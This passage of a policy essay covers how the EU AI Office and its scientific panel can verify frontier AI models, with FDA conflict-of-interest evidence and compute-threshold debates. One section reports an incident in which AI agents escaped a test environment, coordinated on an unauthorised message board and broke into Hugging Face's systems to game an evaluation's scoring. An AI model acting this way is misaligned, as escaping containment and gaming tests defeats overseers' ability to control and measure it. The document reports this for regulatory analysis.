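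According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three policy organisations wrote in an open letter to EU leaders in the autumn of 2026 that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about compute and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. If Tern's developer declares 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office needs somebody who can go through the chip records and find any training run the company left out. Three panel members could advise on that audit, but they would struggle to do it in their spare time.

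### The AI Office's staff and contractors

The AI Office's safety unit had roughly 35 to 40 people in the second half of 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in July. The New York Times put it at about 40 in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported "an additional 38 people", who are probably the same team despite the word "additional".

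The whole Office has about 145 employees, a Commission official told Dagens PS in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, although other counts give about 125. Dagens PS cited an estimate that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and added that the job would probably take more than 150. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). No regulator has done this job before, so there is little experience to base such a target on.

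A small unit can at least concentrate its effort. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, suggested focusing on the few providers with the most capable models. But if the unit divided 40 people among eight developers, each company would get five officials to cover biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

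Hiring more people is slow, largely because EU pay scales cannot match private AI salaries, according to Dagens PS. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reported. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

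These difficulties are the best argument for the panel. Someone who would never work for an EU salary may still advise the Commission for a few days a year, because she can keep her existing job. EU institutions also normally reserve their posts for EU citizens, but 11 panel members come from outside the European Economic Area.

Besides using the panel, the Commission can get around its pay scales by hiring organisations. It put out a 9.08 million euro tender for help with AI safety, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. The contractors model how harm could come about, build tests and brief the Commission on new developments. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the Commission also asks for evaluation tools that stay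 private to it. Private tests are harder to game than public benchmarks because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and will work on it for three years with partners including SaferAI and SecureBio, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it had won the work on sociotechnical risks. SecureBio (2026) said it had already won a US government contract for biological evaluations, so the EU and the US now rely partly on the same specialists.

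If all six contracts run for three years, the tender comes to about 3 million euros a year, or half a million per lot. ARC Prize spent up to $26,000 on one run of its game benchmark. At that price, half a million euros would pay for about 20 runs, with no money left for staff to analyse them.

Contractors also need supervision from people who can tell a good test from a bad one. The AI Office has some staff who can do this. In July 2025, three members of an international network of AI safety institutes, including the AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests on agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The panel could also review the contractors' work, but Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, would have to stay out of any review of its tests. The rule on ties to AI providers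 does not cover this conflict, because FAR.AI is a contractor of the regulator.

### What the panel can see

Panel members can test a released model as any customer can, but under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, they depend on the AI Office for a company's documents.

The rapporteur for a task makes the request, once at least a third of the members (20 of 60) have authorised it. She must show that she cannot do the task without the information and is asking for no more than she needs. This is hard for an outsider, who may not know which documents exist. Asking for all records of Tern's hacking tests may look too broad, but if she asks for one particular report, she may miss the one she needs.

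The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the two weeks start again if the Office asks for more information. It must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to send to the company, so a favourable assessment doesn't guarantee that one will be sent. Before seeing the company's answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep it safe. The Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a security risk.

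Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read the answer, and only for a limited time, which they can ask to extend. This fits badly with the rule that an alert needs 31 votes, because at least 28 of the members in favour would have to trust what three colleagues concluded from documents they could not read themselves. The Commission could have let all 60 members read the file, since they all sign a confidentiality declaration, but it is much easier to keep a file secure with three readers than with 60.

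Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative face a further obstacle, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can make a request. On a plain reading, members who suspect something about Tern cannot ask for its records until the Commission makes one of them a rapporteur.

Suppose the rapporteur needs a week to collect 20 authorisations, the AI Office takes its two weeks, the company gets four weeks to answer and the security paperwork takes one more. She would open the file eight weeks after deciding to ask for it. An AI Office official investigating the same model would wait only the four weeks given to the company. The difference matters because a much stronger model can appear within three months.

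Panel members did not need this procedure when they contributed questions to the AI Office's own requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the regulation's access rules cover only answers to the panel's requests, so contributing a question to an Office request does not entitle a member to read the reply.

### Panel members as evaluators

A member can see far more if the Commission appoints her to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, and it can evaluate a model on one of two grounds. It can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the documents it requested are insufficient, or it can investigate the systemic risks of a high-impact model, particularly after an alert about a concrete risk. If Tern's developer disputes that Tern is a high-impact model, the Office would be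 safer using the compliance ground, for example to check whether the company should have notified the Commission.

For these evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the Commission's private tests, since a provider that saw the questions could train its next model on them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

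The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators directly, whereas it must recruit others through an open call or a procurement procedure, so the panel gives it a ready supply of evaluators. However, a single professor cannot do the work of a testing team, and the Commission must check that evaluators have proper security protocols or can use someone else's.

The Commission must also consider any contracts an evaluator has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This period is longer than the one in the panel's own rule, so the Commission would have to weigh a job at Tern's developer that ended in May 2026 before letting a member evaluate Tern in November. The developer can also object to an evaluator, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. That standard is high enough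 to keep companies from vetoing evaluators they dislike.

Evaluation work can conflict with a member's work on the panel. Suppose a biologist persuades the panel to issue an alert about the model Tern, and the Commission then appoints her to evaluate it. She may be the best person for the job, but she has already told 59 colleagues that Tern is dangerous and would find it awkward to report that it isn't.

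The 2025 regulation deals with only part of this problem. Its rule on reassigning panel tasks keeps the evaluation from influencing her work on the panel, but that work could still bias the evaluation. The rule also does not stop her from voting on another alert about Tern six months later, when she would know things that she may not tell her colleagues. The Commission could avoid most of the problem by choosing evaluators who had no part in the alert.

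### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States have public bodies that test advanced models but do not regulate the companies that develop them. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The American body is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

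| | EU AI Office | UK institute | US centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis for testing | AI Act | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies |
| Known funding | 9.08 million euros for outside technical help, besides its own staff | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Can compel access to a model | Yes, though its power over unreleased models is uncertain | No | No |
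| Can place a model in a legal high-impact class | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the American figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies the $80 million in the table.

The British institute has done well without legal powers. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by then and still had no access. OpenAI, however, had offered the Commission access to another new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

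This supports the view that companies give access to testers they consider competent. It is weaker evidence about the situation since August, because at the time the Commission could not yet fine a company that refused. Security may also have been a factor. When journalists asked how the Commission would protect a dangerous model, its spokesperson gave no specifics. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give such a model to an office with nowhere safe to run it.

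Even the British institute does not rely only on its own staff. According to Contracts Finder (2025), it had a £2.3 million contract from October 2024 to March 2025 for running a fund for outside evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run.

The American centre shows the risk of relying on government staff alone. It has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre may soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

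Salaried experts may be unable to publish what they find, however skilled they are. Panel members have more freedom because they work mainly for other employers and a majority of them can issue an alert against the AI Office's wishes.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of how much outside experts can learn once a company gives them access. As Stan reported that month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation.

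METR's brief independent investigation, published on 26 August, gave a much fuller picture. About 1,200 agents had taken part in the test. (An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools, so two models can power hundreds of agents.) OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

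These findings change what a regulator should ask. A regulator who knew only about the break-in would concentrate on how well the test environment was isolated, but the message board is a reason to ask how developers monitor communication between agents. The agents' motive also matters, because if they had mainly been trying to get the answers, developers could store the answers elsewhere, but an interest in the scoring could cause trouble in any test that has a scorer.

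The investigation supports the case for access better than the case for salaried staff, since METR's researchers were not Commission officials and were not acting for the panel. But it shows how much work access can involve. At one minute per item, one person would need about seven months of full-time work to read 70,000 messages and files. Software can do much of the sorting, but three panel members with temporary access would still have to be very selective.

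METR also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The Commission can now demand access, but a company could argue that the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release. The Commission's legal claim is therefore weakest for the kind of evidence that METR found most revealing.

### Scoring external evaluators

Providers of high-impact models also use external evaluators for the assessments that the Act and the code of practice require. The AI Office has to decide how far to trust the results. On 15 July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

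A qualified evaluator should know both the relevant field, such as biology, and how to test a model. An independent one should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office published a report on the workshop on 21 October, which it said contains the Office's current views and may change. Participants generally liked the proposal, but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence. Some may well want the system to grade their own organisations favourably, so it would help if the panel, or others with no testing business, checked the final criteria.

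If the Office ranks evaluators only by their total score, a high score for qualifications can make up for a low one for independence. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 4 for independence, and another gets 6 and 7. Both total 13, so excellent scientists who earned half their income from Tern's developer would rank level with a reasonably competent and much more independent team. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this.

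When the Commission appoints its own evaluators, the regulation requires it to take into account any contracts they have had with providers in the past 12 months, though it does not forbid such contracts. Organisations that test models for companies will often have had one, so the most experienced evaluators may be the hardest to appoint.

Common test methods would make it easier to compare results from different evaluators. UK AISI has published guidance, agreed between national institutes, on how third-party evaluators should draw out a model's abilities and keep settings and scoring comparable. An evaluator that followed it would at least leave a record of its choices that the AI Office could check.

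### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 two developers promised outsiders much closer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November describes an embedded evaluator as someone who works for an outside organisation but has employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could notice that a developer had changed its training methods or ignored a warning, which a two-week test of the finished model would probably miss. They could also see models that the company never releases.

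On paper, the Commission can demand similar access under Article 92. But its evaluations need a legal ground and a stated purpose, so they are better suited to investigating a particular concern than to continuous observation. Embedded evaluators can observe continuously, but only while the company wants them there. They depend on its goodwill as much as other testers do, because companies can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press pointed out. Daily contact with the company's staff may make it even harder for embedded evaluators to report bad news.

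The AI Office will hold a workshop on these evaluations in January 2027. Its call covers what embedded evaluators should be able to see, what they may publish, and when a company may redact or delay a report. One idea is for the report to state what the company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Another is to rotate individual evaluators and impose cooling-off periods, which should help keep them from becoming too close to the company.

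Embedded evaluators could reduce the number of testers the AI Office needs, but the Office would still need staff to read the evaluators' reports and notice what was missing. If Anthropic gave its evaluators access to training records and OpenAI did not, the Office would have to decide whether the difference mattered and whether to demand OpenAI's records.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

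Much of this disagreement is about facts that the Commission could publish. It must already report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's information requests and the decisions on them, but the regulation does not require it to publish those reports. The most useful information would be how many requests the panel made, how many the AI Office refused and why, and how long the rest took.

A refusal rate of 40% could mean only two refusals out of five requests, and it would be hard to interpret without the reasons for them. The rate would also leave out any requests the panel didn't make because it expected a refusal. But if the Office approved nearly every request and members got the documents within weeks, it would be much harder to argue that the panel cannot see enough to be useful.

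Better evidence would come from cases where panel members and AI Office staff assessed the same model with the same access, and each group wrote down its conclusions before seeing the other's. If the staff regularly found dangers that the panel missed, the Commission should put more of its money into hiring. If panel members caught mistakes in the staff's methods, such as a badly chosen harness, they would be worth having even with a much larger AI Office. No such comparison was public by early December 2026. The Commission could keep the results confidential while a model is in wide use and publish them once newer models have replaced it, which would rarely take long.

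## Do ties to industry change the advice that experts give?

Many of the people best able to test an advanced model, or to check someone else's test, have taken money from a developer. Banning them from a panel may protect its reputation even if the ties don't affect their advice. It improves the panel's advice only if the ties change what experts recommend and the replacements know enough to do the job. The best evidence on whether ties change recommendations comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because its advisory committees vote on new drugs in public and their members disclose financial ties.

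In 2005 one of these meetings considered the risks of three painkillers. Experts who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among experts without ties. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that without the votes of the experts with ties, the meeting would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. But the press presumably picked up this meeting because it was so striking, which makes it a poor guide to how often ties matter.

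### Votes on new drugs

Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert disclosed a tie, most often consulting work or an investment. The researchers could analyse the voting at 76 meetings, where experts voted yes or no on a particular drug. They separated ties to the company whose drug was under review (the sponsor) from ties to a competitor.

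A further analysis compared experts with and without industry ties at the same meeting. This is a good design because both groups see the same evidence, so a bad drug loses votes from both. Experts with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. If 60 out of 100 experts without ties voted yes, about 66 out of 100 with ties would. Experts with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for it. Experts with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to vote for its drug, but this result came from only 11 meetings, and the margin of error ran from 61% less likely to 39% more likely.

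Lurie and colleagues found no relationship between the share of experts with industry ties and the committee's overall vote, and excluding those experts would not have reversed any meeting's result. They also wrote that each person with a tie made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug, but this overstates the finding because the figure compares individual votes.

Excluding members with ties to industry would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Some of this imbalance would appear even if ties had no effect on how members voted. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and two of the twelve have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 votes to 10, even though they voted like everyone else.

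The FDA paid a consultancy to repeat the analysis on a larger sample. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings up to early 2008, including some on medical devices and biological products. Among non-unanimous votes, removing experts with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18. Removing everyone with any tie would have changed 7 of 139 outcomes. Six of the seven changes were to or from an even split, and the other turned a yes into a no. Four went against the product and three in its favour.

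The FDA also objected that Lurie and colleagues had treated every yes vote as good for the industry, even though an expert who owns shares in a competitor may gain when the drug fails. On the FDA's reading, experts with ties to competitors were voting against their own interests. Lurie and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a favourable attitude to the whole industry. Both could be right. An expert who never votes for personal gain can still be too generous to companies in general, and a regulator should care about that too.

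### One company or several

The clearest evidence of bias comes from Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separates members with ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote among members who have a tie with the odds among members who have none. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column of the table converts her results into votes, using an invented baseline in which members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time.

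| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Votes for the sponsor out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 60 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64 |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69 |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88 |

According to AJMC, an American journal on managed care, she later said that a tie to the sponsor may add about 10 percentage points to the chance of a vote for approval. This fits the increase from 60 to 69. She told Relias Media that being on a company's advisory board and owning part of the company had the strongest association with biased voting. The European AI panel's rule on ties probably allows shareholdings, which are among the ties that the evidence gives most reason to worry about.

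Pham-Kanter had expected more ties to mean more bias, and she offered two explanations for why they did not. The first is that a cardiologist who earns 10,000 dollars from each of five companies can risk annoying one of them more easily than a colleague who earns 50,000 from a single company. The second is that the people whom five companies want to hire may be different to begin with, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If the first is right, an expert could become less biased by taking on more clients. If the second is right, extra clients would only make a biased expert look respectable, and Pham-Kanter warned that some doctors might collect ties for this purpose.

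The difference between one tie and several is also uncertain. The odds ratios of 1.49 and 1.16 are about one standard error apart, calculated from her published p-values, so chance could easily have produced the gap. Her results are decent evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but much weaker evidence that multiple ties are harmless.

Companies also don't choose at random which experts to form ties with. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already likes its drug, in which case she would have voted for it without the fee. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that ties affect members' votes. The evidence was consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to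 six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. These are the most striking figures in this literature, but much of the difference probably reflects the same kind of selection, because companies often pay the travel costs of patients who will speak well of a drug.

Other problems could hide a real effect. The FDA screens members before each meeting, so the studies cover only the ties it allowed. They also miss later payments. A *Science* investigation, summarised by Medical Xpress (2018), found that some advisers received significant payments after the vote from makers of drugs they had reviewed, or from competitors. Researchers would have counted an adviser who hoped for such a payment among the members without ties, making the two groups look more alike than they were.

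### When Congress restricted ties

In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant to experts with financial conflicts, and in 2012 it removed the cap, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The cap let researchers see what happens when a regulator excludes such experts. Cooper and Golec found that after it was introduced, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. Supporters of the cap who thought experts with ties were too lenient toward drug companies would have expected approval votes to fall.

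In 2007 the FDA also switched from having members vote one after another to having them vote simultaneously, as *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* describes. A member who no longer hears a respected colleague vote no may be more willing to vote yes, so the new procedure could explain some of the increase. The fall in expertise is harder to explain this way. It also fits Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*, which reported that recruiting advisers had been a persistent challenge, especially since the FDA tightened its conflict rules.

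*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that whether ties bias votes depends on what counts as a tie. Experts with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups explained their votes better than money did.

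Cooper and Golec also tried to assess the quality of the committees' advice, which a comparison of votes does not measure. According to Gaffney's (2015) *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, they found that committees with conflicts recommended approval in 70.0% of cases and committees without them in 69.1%. The FDA approved 75.2% and 71.1% of the drugs in these two groups, respectively. Gaffney pointed out that similar rates do not mean that the committees and the FDA approved the same drugs.

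The researchers used share prices as a second benchmark. Committees with conflicts of interest made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approval votes that surprised investors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investors can find out who is on a committee. If they expect a biased vote, the share price will already reflect it, and the vote won't surprise them.

Members of these committees seem to favour a compromise. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* reports a survey of more than 400 current and former members, in which 67% said that experts with conflicts of interest should take part without a vote, 23% would let them vote and 10% would exclude them. Experts without a vote can still share their knowledge, but they can also influence the discussion, and none of the voting studies measures that influence well.

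### Counting ties at the food authority

Much of the dispute over the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has been about how many of its experts have ties to industry, and much less about how those ties affect their advice. EFSA introduced new rules for assessing its experts in 2012. A year later, *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority have conflicts of interest* (2013), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that almost 60% of the experts on EFSA's panels had direct or indirect links with industries the authority regulates. Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that follows research on food packaging, gave the count as 122 of 209 experts. The campaigners criticised EFSA for relying on experts to assess themselves. EFSA rejected the charge that loopholes in its rules could compromise its science, according to Chemistry World's *European Food Safety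 Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes in rules governing conflicts*.

The group repeated the exercise with 211 declarations in *Recruitment Errors* (2017) and found that 46% of the experts had conflicts. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017), the group said the share might have fallen because EFSA had recruited more experts without industry links, or because experts had left more out of their declarations. EFSA replied that the group seemed to want to exclude people merely because they worked for well-respected scientific institutes. The group could therefore count a toxicologist at a public institute that takes some industry money as having a conflict when EFSA would not.

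The European Parliament sided with the campaigners. Food Packaging Forum reported that Parliament had demanded four years in a row that EFSA be more independent, and that in April 2017 it called for a ban on experts with financial interests linked to companies whose substances EFSA evaluates. EFSA's management board was due to adopt new rules that June, and Corporate Europe Observatory considered the draft too weak.

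Later counts have not settled whether conflicts of interest became less common. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reported that almost half of the 16 members of a newly appointed EFSA panel on such crops were involved in developing genetically engineered plants. It saw no improvement from 2012 to 2015, when 11 of 19 members had conflicts. But the two figures may not measure the same thing, because a university scientist can develop a plant with public money rather than industry funding.

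To learn whether ties to industry change advice, researchers would have to compare how experts with and without ties judged the same substance. Even a perfect count of ties would not show this, because a panel with ties might reach the same limit for a pesticide as a panel without them, or a much looser one.

### From drugs to AI models

The studies of drug advisory committees are the best available guide to how industry ties might affect an AI panel's advice, but the two settings differ in important ways.

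Only a handful of companies lead AI development. Under the AI Act, models are judged against the most advanced ones, so a decision about one company's model can affect all its rivals. An expert with a tie to any of these companies therefore has some stake in almost every case. In medicine, by contrast, a specialist with ties to a maker of heart drugs can judge a skin cream without a conflict.

The few developers also share an interest in how the regulator tests models, so ties to several of them may be less reassuring than in Pham-Kanter's study. A panel member might consult for Tern's developer and two of its rivals. In a vote on an alert about Tern, one client stands to lose and the other two may gain, so her interests partly cancel out. But if the panel votes on a test method that makes every model look less capable, all three clients could benefit because their models could stay out of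 the high-impact class, and all her ties would give her a reason to support the method.

Much of the panel's advice will concern how to test models, and it is hard to say which recommendation a biased expert would make. A vote in favor of a drug plainly helps its sponsor. But counting a model's cheating as failure lowers its score, which helps a company trying to avoid designation and hurts one trying to impress customers. Researchers studying bias would have to write down who gains from each option before they looked at who recommended it.

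They would also have to allow for bias that has nothing to do with money. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter in a report on the FDA's committees, treats "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts. An expert who spent three years building a benchmark may sincerely overrate it, and her declaration of interests might show nothing unusual.

External evaluators paid by the developers they test are probably the closest match to the advisory board members in Pham-Kanter's study, especially if one developer provides most of their income. In finance, some of the proxy advisers that tell shareholders how to vote at company meetings have a similar conflict of interest because they also sell services to the companies. *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* reports that one such adviser favoured company management and that, for most types of proposal,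 it did so less after a new competitor entered the market. Shareholders buy the proxy adviser's recommendations, so they can switch to a more honest firm. Competition might not help with AI testing if developers choose their own evaluators, because they could switch to more lenient ones.

A bias as large as the one found at the FDA would rarely change the outcome of a vote by the whole European panel. If 12 of its 60 members had an exclusive tie to Tern's developer and each was 10 percentage points less likely to support an alert, the alert would lose about one vote on average. The risk is greater in the groups of three that draft the advice, especially if the member with the tie is the rapporteur.

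### How the European panel could be studied

Outsiders can already read the panel members' declarations, but they have no votes or advice to compare them with. If the Commission recorded how each member votes and released the records after a delay, researchers could repeat the FDA studies for this panel.

Researchers would also need to count absences, because an alert requires a majority of all members, and a member who wants to protect a developer can do so by not voting. If the panel used a silence procedure, which treats no reply as agreement, nobody could tell members who agreed from members who had not read the draft. Researchers should also check where members work two or three years after their terms end, to find rewards that don't appear in their declarations of interest.

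Researchers would need many votes to tell whether members with ties vote differently. Suppose 15 members have ties, and one group votes yes 60% of the time and the other 70%. By a standard sample-size calculation, researchers would need about 16 votes of the full panel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would really need more, because the same people vote each time and influence one another. A panel that rarely issues alerts may not hold that many votes in a decade. A regulator can also stop asking for formal votes, which would leave no record to study. CSPI (2024), an American consumer group, argued for keeping votes at the FDA's advisory committees after the agency's commissioner said their outcome should get less emphasis.

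An experiment would be quicker and would avoid the problem that ties are not random. The AI Office could write a test report on an invented model and send it to all 60 members, with half of them, chosen at random, receiving a copy that names one real developer and the rest a copy that names another. Each member would say whether the results justified an alert and which further tests to run. If members with ties to a developer were more lenient when the report named it, and other members were not, the ties would be the most likely reason. Members would know that it was an exercise and might take more care to be impartial, so finding no difference would prove little. But the exercise would need no confidential documents, and the Commission could repeat it with questions about test methods, where the FDA's voting records help least.

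## Should designation rest on a compute threshold or on expert judgement?

Regulators can limit the effect of biased advice by relying on less of it. The AI Act already does this for the largest models by setting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Checking whether a model passed it is mostly arithmetic, so an expert with shares in the developer should get the same answer as one without. Critics reply that compute is the wrong thing to measure, and that somebody has to look at what each model can do.

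### The case for a number

A developer knows a model's training compute before it knows much else about the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, estimates that a company can be sure of exceeding the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run starts. The run then takes two to six months, and there is no model to test until it is well advanced.

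Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of training and the share of top speed that the chips reached. Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented model, used 4,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, for 62.5 days (5.4 million seconds), at 40% of top speed:

4,000 x 10^15 x 5.4 x 10^6 x 0.4 = 8.64 x 10^24 FLOP

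This matches the figure the developer declared. A cloud company that rented out the chips could confirm their number and how long they were rented, but perhaps not the 40%. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, and at 50% Tern would have used 1.08 x 10^25 FLOP and crossed the threshold. The number is therefore quite easy to dispute for a model near the threshold, though hard to dispute for one at three times that level.

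A compute threshold applies the same figure to every company, and a company can work out its duties without guessing what a panel will think of its model. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defended such thresholds as a way to find the models that deserve closer scrutiny. He later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study. Some of industry agrees, at least for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy because benchmarks don't yet offer enough legal certainty.

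Even calculating a model's training compute requires some judgement about what to count. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, and concede that a company could use this rule to hide compute. They also lean towards excluding compute used to generate synthetic data, although Recital 111 of the Act includes it.

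### Getting more from less compute

The case for expert judgement starts with evidence that compute predicts capability less well than it used to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how developers train their models, reported in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI apparently gained more from additional training on a smaller model than from another very large initial training run. This is a good reason not to rank models by compute, but a weaker argument against the threshold, because both models were probably well above 10^25.

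Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute. The estimates that *The Closing Window* (2026) cites run from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Over two years, the compute that buys what 10^25 FLOP used to buy falls to:

- at threefold a year, 10^25 / 3^2 = 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP
- at sixtyfold a year, 10^25 / 60^2 = 2.8 x 10^21 FLOP

Tern's 4,000 chips could do the first in about eight days. One of those chips could do the second in about 80 days, and no regulator can watch everyone who owns a single chip. The estimates are so far apart that nobody can say with much confidence how fast a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

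Training compute hardly reflects some gains in capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original training run's compute, and that a smaller model trained on a larger one's output can reach comparable abilities with much less compute. It also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

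A model can also do better because its user lets it reason for longer or gives it better software. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold does not account for these gains. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher with a different harness and no extra training. The paper still considers compute useful for a first screening of models, but not for governing what happens after training.

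Defenders of the threshold have a reasonable answer to the efficiency figures. According to Erben and colleagues, developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save compute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training run would be 16 to 25 times bigger after two years, and a model trained with 1.1 x 10^24 FLOP would match the leading models of two years earlier but not the current ones.

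Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of the high-impact class. The Act defines the class relative to the most advanced models, so a model that only matches a former leader doesn't belong in it. But suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Two years later, a model trained with a ninth of that compute could give the same help, which would be just as dangerous even if better models existed. Tracking the most advanced models therefore means raising the threshold over time, while guarding against a particular danger means lowering it, and much of the argument about compute comes from this difference in aims.

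### Up, down or unchanged

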